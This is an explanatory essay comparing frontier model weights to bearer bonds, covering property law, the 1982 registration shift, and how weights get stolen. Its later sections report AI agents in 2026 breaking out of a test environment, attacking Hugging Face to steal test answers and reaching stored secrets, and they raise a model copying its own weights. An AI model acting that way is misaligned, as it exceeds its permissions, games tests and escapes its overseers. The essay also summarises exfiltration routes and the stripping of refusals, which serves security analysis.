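# Model weights as a bearer instrument: whether the 1982 US move to registered debt is a template for tracing who holds frontier models

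## Bearer bonds, registered bonds and model weights

A bearer instrument is a document whose physical holder is presumed to own the right written on it. Until the early 1980s many American bonds took this form, and no central list showed who owned them. In 1982 the US Congress attached tax penalties to new bearer bonds, and issuers switched almost entirely to bonds whose owners appear on a register. The question is whether a government could use that switch as a template for finding out who holds copies of the most capable AI models' weights, the numbers at the core of a trained model.

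A model's weights are numbers, and anyone who has a copy of them, enough computing power and a modest amount of code can run the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, describes getting hold of the weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". RAND (2024), the American research organisation, counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best in the world, and arguably a second. The press reports behind that count concern a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. A rival firm or a foreign state could hold a leaked copy without appearing on any list, which is roughly the problem US tax collectors had with holders of bearer bonds.

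### How a bond pays its holder

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell. The issuer, which may be a national government, a state or a company, borrows a sum (the principal) and promises to repay it on a fixed date. Until then it pays interest, usually twice a year. For example, the issuer of a twenty-year, $10,000 bond with 6 percent annual interest makes forty payments of $300, one every six months, and repays the $10,000 at the end. Anyone who buys the bond before then buys the right to the remaining payments, so the issuer needs a way to tell whom to pay each time.

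Whoever holds the certificate for a bearer bond is presumed to own the bond. The certificate comes with forty coupons, one for each interest payment. When a payment falls due, the holder clips the coupon and presents it at a bank, which presents it to the issuer's paying agent, the firm (often also a bank) that pays interest on the issuer's behalf. The US Supreme Court described this process in *South Carolina v. Baker* (1988; text on FindLaw), a case about the 1982 statute. The holder is paid without the issuer learning their name. To sell the bond, the owner only has to hand over the certificate. But an owner who loses the certificate to fire or theft usually cannot recover its value.

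The issuer of a registered bond has a central list of owners and commonly hires a transfer agent, a firm that maintains the list. On the payment date, the paying agent sends $300 by cheque or electronic transfer to the registered owner, who doesn't need to clip or present a coupon. To sell the bond, the owner instructs the transfer agent to replace their name with the buyer's. If there is a paper certificate, the agent cancels it and issues a new one to the buyer. A thief gains much less by stealing the certificate than by stealing a bearer bond, because the interest still goes to the person named on the list.

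An investigator cannot always learn from the central list who benefits from a bond. In a footnote to the same opinion, the justices distinguished the record owner, whose name is on the list, from the beneficial owner, who enjoys the benefits of the asset. Sellers can transfer beneficial ownership of most types of registered bonds without any change to the list.

Bonds are commonly held in book entry, a system in which they change hands through a change in an account record, without any paper moving. The issuer's list may name a depository, a company that keeps securities for banks and brokers, as the owner of an entire bond issue. Brokers have accounts at the depository, and investors have accounts with the brokers. When one investor sells to another, the brokers and the depository adjust their books, but the issuer's list doesn't change. A tax inspector who wants the investor's name has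 to get it from the broker. In practice, therefore, "registered" means that a chain of records, sometimes with several links, leads to the owner. Adopting the system for AI would mean adopting this chain of records as well as the issuer's list.

### What model weights are

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations. The weights are the learned numbers in those operations. NTIA, the telecommunications and information agency within the US Department of Commerce, explains that training sets the weights' values, which determine the content of the output. In training, the developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the developer's objective.

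Weights are only one part of a commercial product such as a chatbot. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) uses three tests, based on an OECD description, to separate the model from the rest of the system. A component belongs to the model if it is a core part that the system needs to produce outputs, if its parameters change while the developer is building the model, and if they usually stay fixed after deployment. Weights pass all three tests. A database that the system searches for relevant documents while answering has no such parameters, so it belongs to the wider system. Someone who took a chatbot's weights would therefore have the model's abilities but not the company's document database.

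The size of a model's weight file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes. Engineers can also round the weights to lower precision, which is called quantization. At half a byte per weight, the same model shrinks to 500 gigabytes, generally with some loss of quality. Quantization makes it harder to identify a model by its file, because it produces a different file that works much the same.

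In 2024 RAND put the size of frontier models, meaning those at least as capable as any in existence when their developers build them, in the range of terabytes and expected it to grow substantially. RAND considered this size an advantage for defenders, since a large transfer is easier to notice or block. The advantage is limited, because a terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. *Certified Safe* describes the weights as what amounts to a single computer file, which is nearly right, although developers often split the file into pieces for convenience.

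RAND names two other things that the holder of such a file would need. One is the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. It contains far less information than the weights, many employees have to know it, and an engineer could memorize it and leave the building with it. Someone who had only the weights might be able to infer the architecture from the weights' structure.

The other is computing power. To run at a useful speed, the model has to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen chips. Buying them is a serious expense for a private person but a small one for a company or a state, and cloud firms rent such chips by the hour. RAND cited an estimate that the model costs less than half a cent to run for every thousand tokens (fragments of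 words, together making about 750 words). It gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are old, but training still costs far more than running a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The bearer of a bond has to go back to the issuer's paying agent, through a bank, every six months to collect interest, but a holder of model weights who has the chips to run them never needs to go back to the developer.

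### Closed and open-weight models

Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file on computers that it owns or rents, and users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do when it hosts a model this way, which includes monitoring use, limiting its rate, investigating abuse, cutting off a customer, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone else has downloaded.

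An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Release is irreversible for practical purposes. NTIA points out that a website can take the file down, but people who already have it can pass it on by other means. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server, designed to escape control by any one party. Once a model is released, users can copy, modify and redistribute it without the developer being able to see what they do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes this point central to its account of the risks.

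Developers who publish weights have reasons for doing so. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to the developer. Researchers can audit the model, and speakers of a language the developer neglected can adapt it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues against open release at the frontier, but it acknowledges these benefits and supports preserving them for less capable models.

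Some arrangements fall between open and closed. NTIA describes developers giving weights to vetted researchers but not to the public, and licences that forbid certain uses or onward distribution, though these licences can be hard to enforce. A company may also customise an open-weight model and keep its version closed. For tracing holders, the important difference is how many people may lawfully have the file. A closed model has few enough lawful holders that somebody could, in principle, list them by name.

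### Who holds copies of a closed model

A custodian is an organisation that holds a copy of the weights, whether or not it owns any legal rights in them. The developer is one custodian. In October 2023 OpenAI was unusually clear about who else held its weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports OpenAI's statement that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and "our technology partner Microsoft", and that everyone else had access through an API. By OpenAI's account, then, those weights had two custodians, OpenAI and Microsoft.

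Less than two years later there was at least one more. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported in January that OpenAI and Microsoft would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the machine. The Los Alamos director, Thom Mason, called it the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computing resource of this kind.

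On that network, the model has access to some of the most sensitive US nuclear weapons data, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). OpenAI presumably cannot monitor how the model is used there as it does on its own service.

Cloud hosts are harder to count. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of working chips, says that training tends to take place on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control. Serving the model to customers spreads it across rented chips, shared data centres and sites in different regions, while the weights stay the same through millions of requests. Each group of chips that runs the model independently needs its own copy in memory, so the number of copies rises with demand, and a single custodian may have hundreds. The developer, the cloud company that rents out the chips and the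 landlord of the data centre may also be three separate firms, and it is not obvious which of them "holds" the copy. An outsider would have to piece together the list for a particular model from announcements like the one from Los Alamos.

### The comparison as a proposal

People already use the word "custody" for weights, mostly when they want hardware to enforce it. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published a "Weight Custody Manifest", an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) pointed out in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips, so it is an early design and not yet a working safeguard. *AI Security Priorities* discusses future international agreements in which hardware custody would let countries verify one another's commitments about who can use a model.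 These schemes control where a file can run, whereas a bond register only records who holds each bond.

*Proof of Retention*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, comes closer to the idea of a register. It addresses the risk that a company could delete an old model without outsiders knowing. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders cannot check. The essay proposes a cryptographic counterpart to a public notary or a register of deeds, which would let a company prove that it still has the weights. A register for tracing custody would instead have to account for everyone else who holds them, since the company's own possession is not in doubt.

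The comparison with bearer bonds rests on two claims that need testing. The first is that an unrecorded copy of a frontier model is much like bearer paper. The second is that a rule giving developers and hosts a strong enough reason to record every copy could do for weights what the 1982 statute did for debt. Either claim could fail separately. Unlike a bond certificate, a file stays with the sender when it is transferred, so a list of holders could become wrong within hours without anyone missing a copy. Congress could also take away existing favourable tax treatment from issuers and investors who stayed with bearer bonds. A government that wanted a register of weights would need to find something that AI developers and their hosts would be as unwilling to lose.

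## Whether holding weights is like holding a bearer bond

Someone who compares a copy of a model's weights to bearer paper is making several claims at once, because a bearer bond has several separate properties. Written out as premises, the comparison is that, for bonds and weights alike:

1. The thing is useful to whoever holds it.
2. People can hold it and hand it over without leaving a record.
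3. The law presumes that the holder owns it.
4. Handing it over transfers the right to it.
5. An honest buyer can become its owner even if the seller stole it.
6. An issuer owes the holder money.
7. Only one person can hold it at a time.

Weights satisfy the first two premises, except when the files are encrypted or the holder has no chips, and fail the other five. The first two are enough to create a tracing problem. But a bond register is effective in large part because of properties that weights lack, most importantly an issuer that can refuse to pay anyone who isn't on the register.

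### How an honest buyer comes to own a stolen bond

A thief normally cannot pass on ownership of stolen goods. If someone steals a bicycle and sells it to an honest buyer, the original owner can take it back, and the buyer has to pursue the thief for the money. An honest buyer who pays for a negotiable document, however, takes it free of earlier owners' claims.

The leading case is *Miller v Race*, which the English Court of King's Bench decided on 31 January 1758. In December 1756 William Finney posted a Bank of England note for £21 10s to a man in Chipping Norton. A robber took it from the mail that night. By the next day it had reached Miller, an innkeeper, who accepted it in the ordinary course of business without knowing of the robbery. Finney asked the Bank to stop payment. When Miller presented the note, a clerk named Race refused to pay it or give it back, and Miller sued him.

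Unenumerated's *From Contracts to Money* (2006), a blog post, reprints much of the argument and judgment in *Miller v Race*. Race's lawyer, Sir Richard Lloyd, argued that the note was only evidence of a debt, that it still belonged to Finney, and that a robber had no right to it that he could pass on. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, ruled for Miller and said Lloyd was comparing bank notes to the wrong things. People treated them as cash, so they were "as much money, as guineas themselves are". He added that trade would suffer if everyone who took a note had to worry about its history.

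Mansfield set limits on the rule in *Miller v Race*. The owner of stolen money can sue for it until someone honest accepts it as payment. Mansfield also remarked that a note for £1,000 might have been suspicious, whereas the note in this case was small. A buyer who should have been suspicious gets less protection.

The decision itself doesn't cover bonds, because Mansfield distinguished bank notes from "securities". Later courts extended the principle, and in *Goodwin v Robarts* (1876) the House of Lords applied it to certificates for foreign government bonds, which the London market already treated as transferable by delivery.

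In the United States the rule is now in the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that the states enact with small variations. Article 3 covers negotiable instruments such as cheques and promissory notes. It protects a "holder in due course", roughly someone who took the instrument for value, in good faith and without notice of any problem with it. Article 8 covers investment securities, including most bonds. Under section 8-114, someone who produces a genuine certificate, such as the holder of a bearer bond, can generally collect on it unless the issuer proves a defence. Under section 8-303, a buyer who gives value, has no notice of a rival claim and takes delivery of a bearer certificate becomes a "protected purchaser" and owns it free of that claim.

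Suppose a burglar takes the $10,000 bond with $300 coupons from its owner's desk and sells it for $9,500 to a dealer who has no reason to suspect it was stolen. The dealer now owns the bond. The original owner can sue the burglar if he is found, but cannot recover the bond from the dealer, who will collect the remaining coupons and eventually the $10,000. If the police had caught the burglar before he sold the bond, it would have gone back to its owner.

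A burglar who steals a registered bond also needs the owner's signature or a change to the issuer's list. A buyer who relies on a forged signature is protected only if the issuer registers the transfer, and an issuer that registers a forged transfer generally has to make good the original owner's loss. Issuers and their transfer agents therefore have a financial reason to check who is requesting a transfer.

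### What a developer owns in its weights

A developer can claim trade secret and contract rights in a closed model's weights with some confidence, and copyright with much less. Nobody acquires any of these rights just by having a copy.

Trade secret law fits model weights best. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The weights of a closed frontier model should easily meet this definition. The developer can sue a thief for damages and ask a court to forbid further use, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. But if the thief posts the file online and thousands of people download it, a court may well find that the weights are no longer secret. The developer would still have a claim against the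 thief, but probably little against the downloaders.

Contracts cover the people the developer chose to trust. A cloud host or national laboratory that receives weights can agree not to copy them or pass them on, but a thief has made no such agreement. The Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, explains in *Digital Assets* (2025), a summary of its 2023 report, that property rights can in principle be enforced against anyone, whereas personal rights can be enforced only against someone who has taken on a relevant legal duty.

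Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled. US copyright requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a machine-made picture. Training sets the weights automatically, without an engineer choosing any of the numbers. A developer can reply that its engineers chose the data, the architecture and the training objective, and that the weights are part of a computer program, which copyright can protect. But copyright doesn't cover methods of operation, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v Rural Telephone* (1991) that hard work alone does not earn protection. Meta invoked copyright in 2023 when it asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading its leaked weights. Such a request doesn't require a court to decide whether the copyright exists.

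These are all rights in the information. Whether a person can own the file itself, as they can own a bond certificate, is a separate question. The Law Commission concluded that English law does not recognise property rights in digital files as currently designed. Its main reason is that files are not "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use of them does not necessarily interfere with anyone else's. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission reached the same view of information in general, which it considered "neither rivalrous nor independent". In December 2025 Parliament passed an act confirming that digital things can be property even if they fit neither of the traditional legal categories, but it left the courts to decide which qualify.

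American courts are less consistent. In *Thyroff v Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court allowed an insurance agent to sue over electronic records as he could have sued over paper ones. The insurer had repossessed his computer system and cut him off from his own data. Like the owner of a stolen bond, he no longer had what was taken, whereas a developer whose weights leak still has them.

That difference mattered in the case of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who uploaded some of Goldman Sachs's trading code to a server in Germany in 2009, shortly before he left the bank. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York reversed his conviction under the National Stolen Property Act, which covers stolen goods, because he had taken no physical object and had not deprived Goldman of the use of its code. The court also found the federal trade secrets statute too narrow to cover his case, and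 Congress widened it later that year. So the law can punish someone who copies weights, but it treats the copying mainly as theft of a trade secret.

Possession is also poor evidence of any right in weights. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's o3 on its own supercomputer, and nobody infers from this that it owns the model. If a stranger had a copy of an unreleased model, people would presume they had no right to it, since the developer has so few reasons to have given it to them.

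### Stolen weights sold to an innocent buyer

Suppose an engineer copies a closed model's weights and sells them through a shell company for $5 million. The buyer, a software firm, believes it is getting a licensed model. Unlike the dealer's purchase in the bond case, this purchase does not end the developer's claims.

Under trade secret law, the firm is not liable for using the weights until it knows or has reason to know where they came from. Once the developer's lawyers write to explain, continued use becomes misappropriation and a court can order the firm to stop. In exceptional circumstances, the court may instead let the firm continue if it pays a reasonable royalty. If copyright exists in the weights, the firm's position is worse, because ignorance is no defence to infringement, although it can reduce the damages. The firm can sue the shell company for its $5 million if the company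 still exists.

It is also hard to be an innocent buyer of frontier weights. Few organisations can produce them, so a buyer offered such a file by an unknown company has as much reason for suspicion as an innkeeper offered a £1,000 note. An innocent purchase is more plausible if the seller has disguised the model, because a version that has been quantized, trained somewhat further and renamed might fool a careful buyer.

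Mansfield's reasoning helps explain the different outcomes. He protected Miller because trade depended on people being able to accept notes without asking where they came from. The public has no comparable interest in a market where people can buy closed weights without asking how the seller got them. Open-weight models do circulate freely, but their users can rely on the developer's published licence and don't need a rule that gives good-faith buyers title to stolen copies. A legislature could create such a rule for weights, but I can't think of a reason it would want to.

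### Why an ordinary file fails the test of control

The UCC has a digital counterpart to bearer paper. Article 12, added in 2022, covers "controllable electronic records" such as bitcoin. Shadid (2025), in *Corporate and Commercial FLASHPOINTS June 2025*, counted thirty states that had adopted it and described control of such a record as the functional equivalent of possessing a traditional asset.

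The test is in section 12-105, which New York enacted in the same form as the model text. Under the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026), a person has control of a record if they can do all of the following:

- enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record;
- prevent others from enjoying substantially all of that benefit, as an exclusive power;
- transfer control to someone else, also as an exclusive power;
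- readily identify themselves as having these powers, whether by name, account number or cryptographic key.

A cryptographic key is enough to meet the last requirement, so a holder can have control without giving a name. The Law Commission observes that some digital assets function much like "digital bearer instruments".

Article 12 also protects honest buyers. The model text in the District of Columbia Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code Amendment Act of 2023* (2023) defines a "qualifying purchaser" as one who obtains control for value, in good faith and without notice of a property claim. Such a buyer takes the record free of property claims. Shadid gives the example of a hacker who steals bitcoin and sells it to an innocent buyer. The buyer owns the bitcoin, and the original owner's claim fails, as it would for a bearer bond. Some scholars dispute whether the wording achieves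 this result, because a hacker arguably has no interest to sell, but the drafters clearly intended it.

The rule works for bitcoin because a sale deprives the seller of the coin. The seller may keep a copy of the old key, but the network will not accept a second payment from the same coin. As Shadid explains, a transfer must leave the transferor unable to use the record. A sale of model weights does not do this if the seller keeps a copy, because the copy still works as well as it did before.

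Someone with a leaked copy fails the test because they cannot stop the developer or other holders from running the model. Article 12's presumption that a person's powers are exclusive does not help them, since it applies only if the person has those powers. A developer whose closed model has never leaked has a better argument. It can keep outsiders away from every copy, and Article 12 allows people to share an exclusive power, so using a trusted host does not necessarily defeat its claim. A transfer is harder because the developer would have to delete every copy it kept, and a buyer has no dependable way to check that it has.

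UNIDROIT (2023), an intergovernmental body in Rome that drafts model rules of private law, considered a similar case in its draft principles on digital assets. Its test of control closely resembles the one in Article 12. If a password-protected Word file is on a hard drive, a person with both the password and access to the drive might have control of the file. To transfer control, that person would have to hand over the password and the drive. Emailing the file would not transfer control, because the recipient would get a new record with identical contents.

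Lawmakers have dealt with copyable documents before by making one copy official. Chattel paper is a record of a debt secured on particular goods, such as a car loan. Under *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 9-105*, a lender can control an electronic version if the system storing it maintains "a single authoritative copy" that identifies the lender. Anyone can duplicate the loan agreement, but the duplicate is harmless because the borrower owes the money only once. A government could designate an authoritative copy of a model's weights in the same way, but every unofficial copy would still run.

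This is also why it matters that weights have no issuer. A bond is valuable because its issuer has promised to pay, so the certificate may be worth very little if the issuer goes bankrupt. The value of weights is in the numbers themselves, so they would work just as well if the developer went bankrupt, and the developer cannot cancel a stolen copy by refusing to honour it.

### Encrypted weights without the key

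Encryption is the main exception to the premise that weights are useful to whoever holds them. A thief who takes a properly encrypted file without the key has a terabyte of apparently random data and cannot run the model, because guessing a modern 256-bit key is not feasible. Someone with the key but no copy of the file cannot run it either.

A thief who has only the encrypted weights could quickly become able to use them, because a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a scrap of paper. The thief can also store the file for years in the hope of getting the key. Anyone with both can make as many unencrypted copies as they like, so an investigator would need to know who holds the keys as well as who holds the files.

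Encryption could also bring weights closer to a bearer bond in law. Suppose engineers built hardware that held the only usable copy of a model, never released the unencrypted weights, and passed between owners as a sealed unit. The contents might then meet Article 12's test of control, and a thief who sold the unit with its keys to an honest buyer might give that buyer good title to the record. The developer would still have some protection. UNIDROIT gives another example, in which a digital asset contains a dataset that an AI system depends on, and concludes that intellectual property rights in the data survive a transfer to an innocent buyer. Even so, anyone designing such hardware would be wise to have the statute exclude weights from the rule that protects buyers.

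### Weights on a cloud host's disks

When a bank keeps a customer's bearer bond in its vault, the customer still owns the bond. Lawyers have long dealt with this arrangement, and Article 12 includes a version of it in which one person can have control through another who acknowledges holding the record on the first person's behalf. UNIDROIT also notes that a custodian may obtain control of an asset for a client but typically does not become its owner.

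Similarly, a cloud host owns the disks but has no claim to the model stored on them, and its contract with the developer sets out what it may do. If the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the only key, the host cannot run them. But the host's staff can make a usable copy if they can obtain the key or read the unencrypted weights from the chips' memory while the model is running.

An auditor can discover that a bank employee has stolen a bond by counting the certificates in the vault. When an employee of a cloud host copies weights, the original stays where it was, so an inventory of the files would show nothing missing. The host's access logs may show the copying, but only if they cover the route the employee used and the employee cannot alter them. An annual count of authorised copies is therefore a much weaker check for a register than a count of bonds. Tracing an extra copy back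 to the host is even harder than finding it.

### Weights without the chips to run them

Someone with a one-terabyte model on a portable drive but no suitable hardware cannot get much from it at home. They are a little like a bondholder whose next coupon is not due for months, except that the holder of the weights has to find chips rather than just wait.

A copy can still do harm if its holder has no chips, because the holder can rent some or sell the file to a company or state that already has them, and the sale may leave no more of a record than the original theft. The stolen model loses value as newer models overtake it, whereas a bond's issuer owes the same $10,000 however long the holder waits. But a register that listed only the organisations able to run a model would miss the people most likely to be looking for a buyer. The need for chips is still the closest thing weights have to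 a paying agent, because it is the only thing that forces many holders to deal with somebody else.

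## Why untraceable holdings attract illicit use

Before 1982, Americans who wanted to hide money from the Internal Revenue Service had good reasons to put it into bearer bonds. Evidence about those reasons comes from South Carolina's lawsuit against the 1982 statute, in which the Supreme Court appointed a special master, an official who gathers evidence and reports to the justices. *Report of Special Master* (Roberts, 1987) examined how tax evaders used bearer bonds and how much anyone knew about it. No similar body of evidence exists for model weights, so the case for worrying about unrecorded copies rests mostly on who would want one and how they could get it.

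### What evaders liked about bearer bonds

Roberts took his list of useful traits from an economist who testified for the states, the side opposing registration. By this economist's account, bearer bonds helped evaders because:

- they were easy to carry and hide;
- holders could readily sell them at published prices;
- holders were anonymous, and the law required few reports about them;
- they could absorb large amounts of cash.

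Bearer bonds also paid interest, unlike other substitutes for cash. The dispute was about municipal bonds, which states and local governments issue and whose interest was exempt from federal income tax. Roberts thought this interest helped criminals in two ways. The IRS's reporting rules didn't apply to it, and it offset some of a hoard's loss to inflation. At 7 percent inflation, $10,000 in banknotes loses about half its purchasing power in ten years. A $10,000 bond at 6 percent would have paid $6,000 in coupons in that time.

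The states argued that evaders who could no longer use bearer bonds would switch to gold, antiques, stamps or coins. Roberts replied that few of these had all the advantages of a bearer bond and that none paid interest.

### Hidden inheritances and hidden income

The federal estate tax takes a share of what a wealthy person leaves at death, and until 1981 its top rate was 70 percent. The executor lists the dead person's assets, and the IRS can compare the list with bank, brokerage and land records. A bearer bond in a safe deposit box might not appear in any of them. An heir who reached the box before anyone made an inventory could take the bonds without paying the tax and keep collecting the interest. Registration creates records that an inspector can follow from the dead owner to the heir.

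Bearer bonds also interfered with the net-worth method, one of the two basic techniques the IRS used to examine a taxpayer. An inspector calculates the taxpayer's assets minus debts at the start and end of a period. If this net worth has grown by more than the reported income can explain, the inspector suspects unreported income. The method is particularly useful against people with illegal income, because the inspector doesn't need to know where the money came from.

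Suppose a builder reports $50,000 of income for a year. His net worth rose from $200,000 to $290,000, and he spent another $40,000 on living expenses. He must have received $130,000, which is $80,000 more than he reported. If he cannot point to a gift, an inheritance or another innocent source, the IRS will treat the $80,000 as income.

Now suppose he put that $80,000 into bearer bonds and kept them in a drawer. The inspector sees his net worth rise by only $10,000, which together with the $40,000 of spending matches his tax return. If the inspector finds the bonds, the builder can say that he bought them years ago. They would then belong in both the opening and the closing total, and the suspicious increase would disappear. The main difficulty, according to Roberts, was that the IRS might have no way to establish when a taxpayer acquired the bonds. This was a serious problem in court because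 the Supreme Court had held in *Holland v. United States* (1954) that the government must establish the opening net worth with reasonable certainty.

### Three cases from New Jersey

Roberts described three cases in which people used bearer municipal bonds to hide taxable income. In the largest, *United States v. J.B. Hanauer & Co.* (1984), the IRS found that one office of a New Jersey bond firm had bought more than $12 million of the bonds with its customers' cash, most of which was unreported income. In 1972 an IRS investigation led to the conviction of Congressman Cornelius Gallagher for concealing more than $300,000. In *United States v. Genser* (1978), several businessmen hid over $2 million through some 100 bond transactions in five years.

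The states had a reasonable objection to the Hanauer case. The firm's brokers were dishonest and had broken other laws, including the rules on reporting cash transactions. The states argued that a customer of such brokers could hide income in any security, registered or not. Roberts answered that registration would force evaders to commit at least one more crime, falsifying the ownership records, and that they would therefore prefer assets without such records.

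The cases show how people misused the bonds but give little evidence of how often. The government offered no systematic study, and its examples all came from New Jersey because its law enforcement witnesses had worked there. Roberts had no evidence of whether New Jersey was typical. The Treasury gave a sealed IRS investigation of the practice to the National Governors' Association, which had joined the states' side, but the investigation never entered the record. Nobody disputed that tax evasion in general was a large problem, but Roberts conceded that nothing in the record quantified the part involving bearer municipal bonds, whether through estates, capital gains or hidden income.

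He nevertheless found it "altogether reasonable" for Congress to conclude that bearer bonds helped evaders, given what the bonds were like. This is a fair argument, but it shows only that the bonds were a good tool for evasion. The amount evaded could have been billions of dollars or a small fraction of that. Any argument for a register of weights based on the nature of the file will have the same gap in its evidence.

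### Who would want unrecorded weights

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that Banerjee says was written hastily, lists the possible motives. It is useful because Banerjee is sceptical about some of them.

Selling access is one of the weaker motives for stealing a model. A thief who offered a stolen model to the public would have to compete with the developer, which has more chips and lower costs. The developer might also recognise its own model, for example by training it to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase on any service it suspects.

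A rival firm would also learn less from the weights than it might hope, because they reveal the architecture but little about how the developer trained the model, which the rival needs to know to build the next one. A rival can instead train its own model on the original's outputs, which is called distillation. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that three US agencies accuse China-based companies of doing this.

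States have a better reason to steal, particularly if the developer has not yet released the model. Banerjee's example is an internal model that makes AI research five times faster. A country that was behind could use a stolen copy to catch up. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in July 2026 that was more powerful than its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. A state would probably keep quiet about the theft, because admitting it would harm the state diplomatically and lead the developer to tighten its security.

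A thief might also sell the weights to a state. Banerjee suggests a buyer might pay $100 million or more, but doubts the weights are worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The figure is a guess, since there is no public market to set a price.

Model weights appeal to criminals and terrorists who want a model that does what they ask. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological weapons, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. RAND warned in 2024 that a thief could abuse a model "without restrictions or monitoring".

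A criminal can already get much of this legally by downloading an open-weight model. Theft is worth the trouble only if the closed model can do something important that the open ones cannot. The states made a similar point about gold and stamps, but it is stronger here because an open-weight model that is a few months old is a much closer substitute for a frontier model than a stamp collection is for a bond.

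An insider, meaning an employee or contractor with access, could act for any of these buyers or for personal reasons. Banerjee mentions people who believe models should be free and might post the weights online. Such a person wants to keep only their own identity secret.

Banerjee also lists the model itself, which might copy its own weights to computers that nobody is monitoring. Events in 2026 have made this less far-fetched. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) adds that the agents got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which in computing usually means passwords and keys. Anthropic then looked for similar incidents and found that its Claude models had broken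 into three organisations. Neither account describes a model copying its own weights, but a human thief who wanted the weights would also start by looking for passwords and keys.

### How a thief could reach the file

RAND's 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials. It identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and attackers had already used the vast majority of them against other kinds of targets. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. A thief can also bribe or blackmail an employee, get an accomplice hired, or go through a supplier that has access. The list includes hidden devices, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full control of a computer, and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the building.

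If a developer guards its main copy of the weights well but keeps another on a less secure machine, a thief can take that one. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their laptops, but expected the practice to decline. A company cannot protect copies it does not know about, or report them to a register.

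RAND also defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies across the company's network |
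| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying harder; approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; weights encrypted even while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers of security |

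On this scale, a company with weights on laptops has not reached SL2. SL2 does not protect against insiders, who RAND's experts agreed were a significant risk. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on the file's size. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave, which gives defenders time to notice. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a popular model legitimately answers an enormous number of requests every day. A thief could try to hide the stolen data in that traffic.

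In 2024 RAND judged Security Level 5 (SL5) impossible to achieve with the methods then available and thought that developers would probably need help from the national security community. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published in 2025 by IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed a national effort to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is the first version of a standard for data centres. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a US presidential directive told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries.

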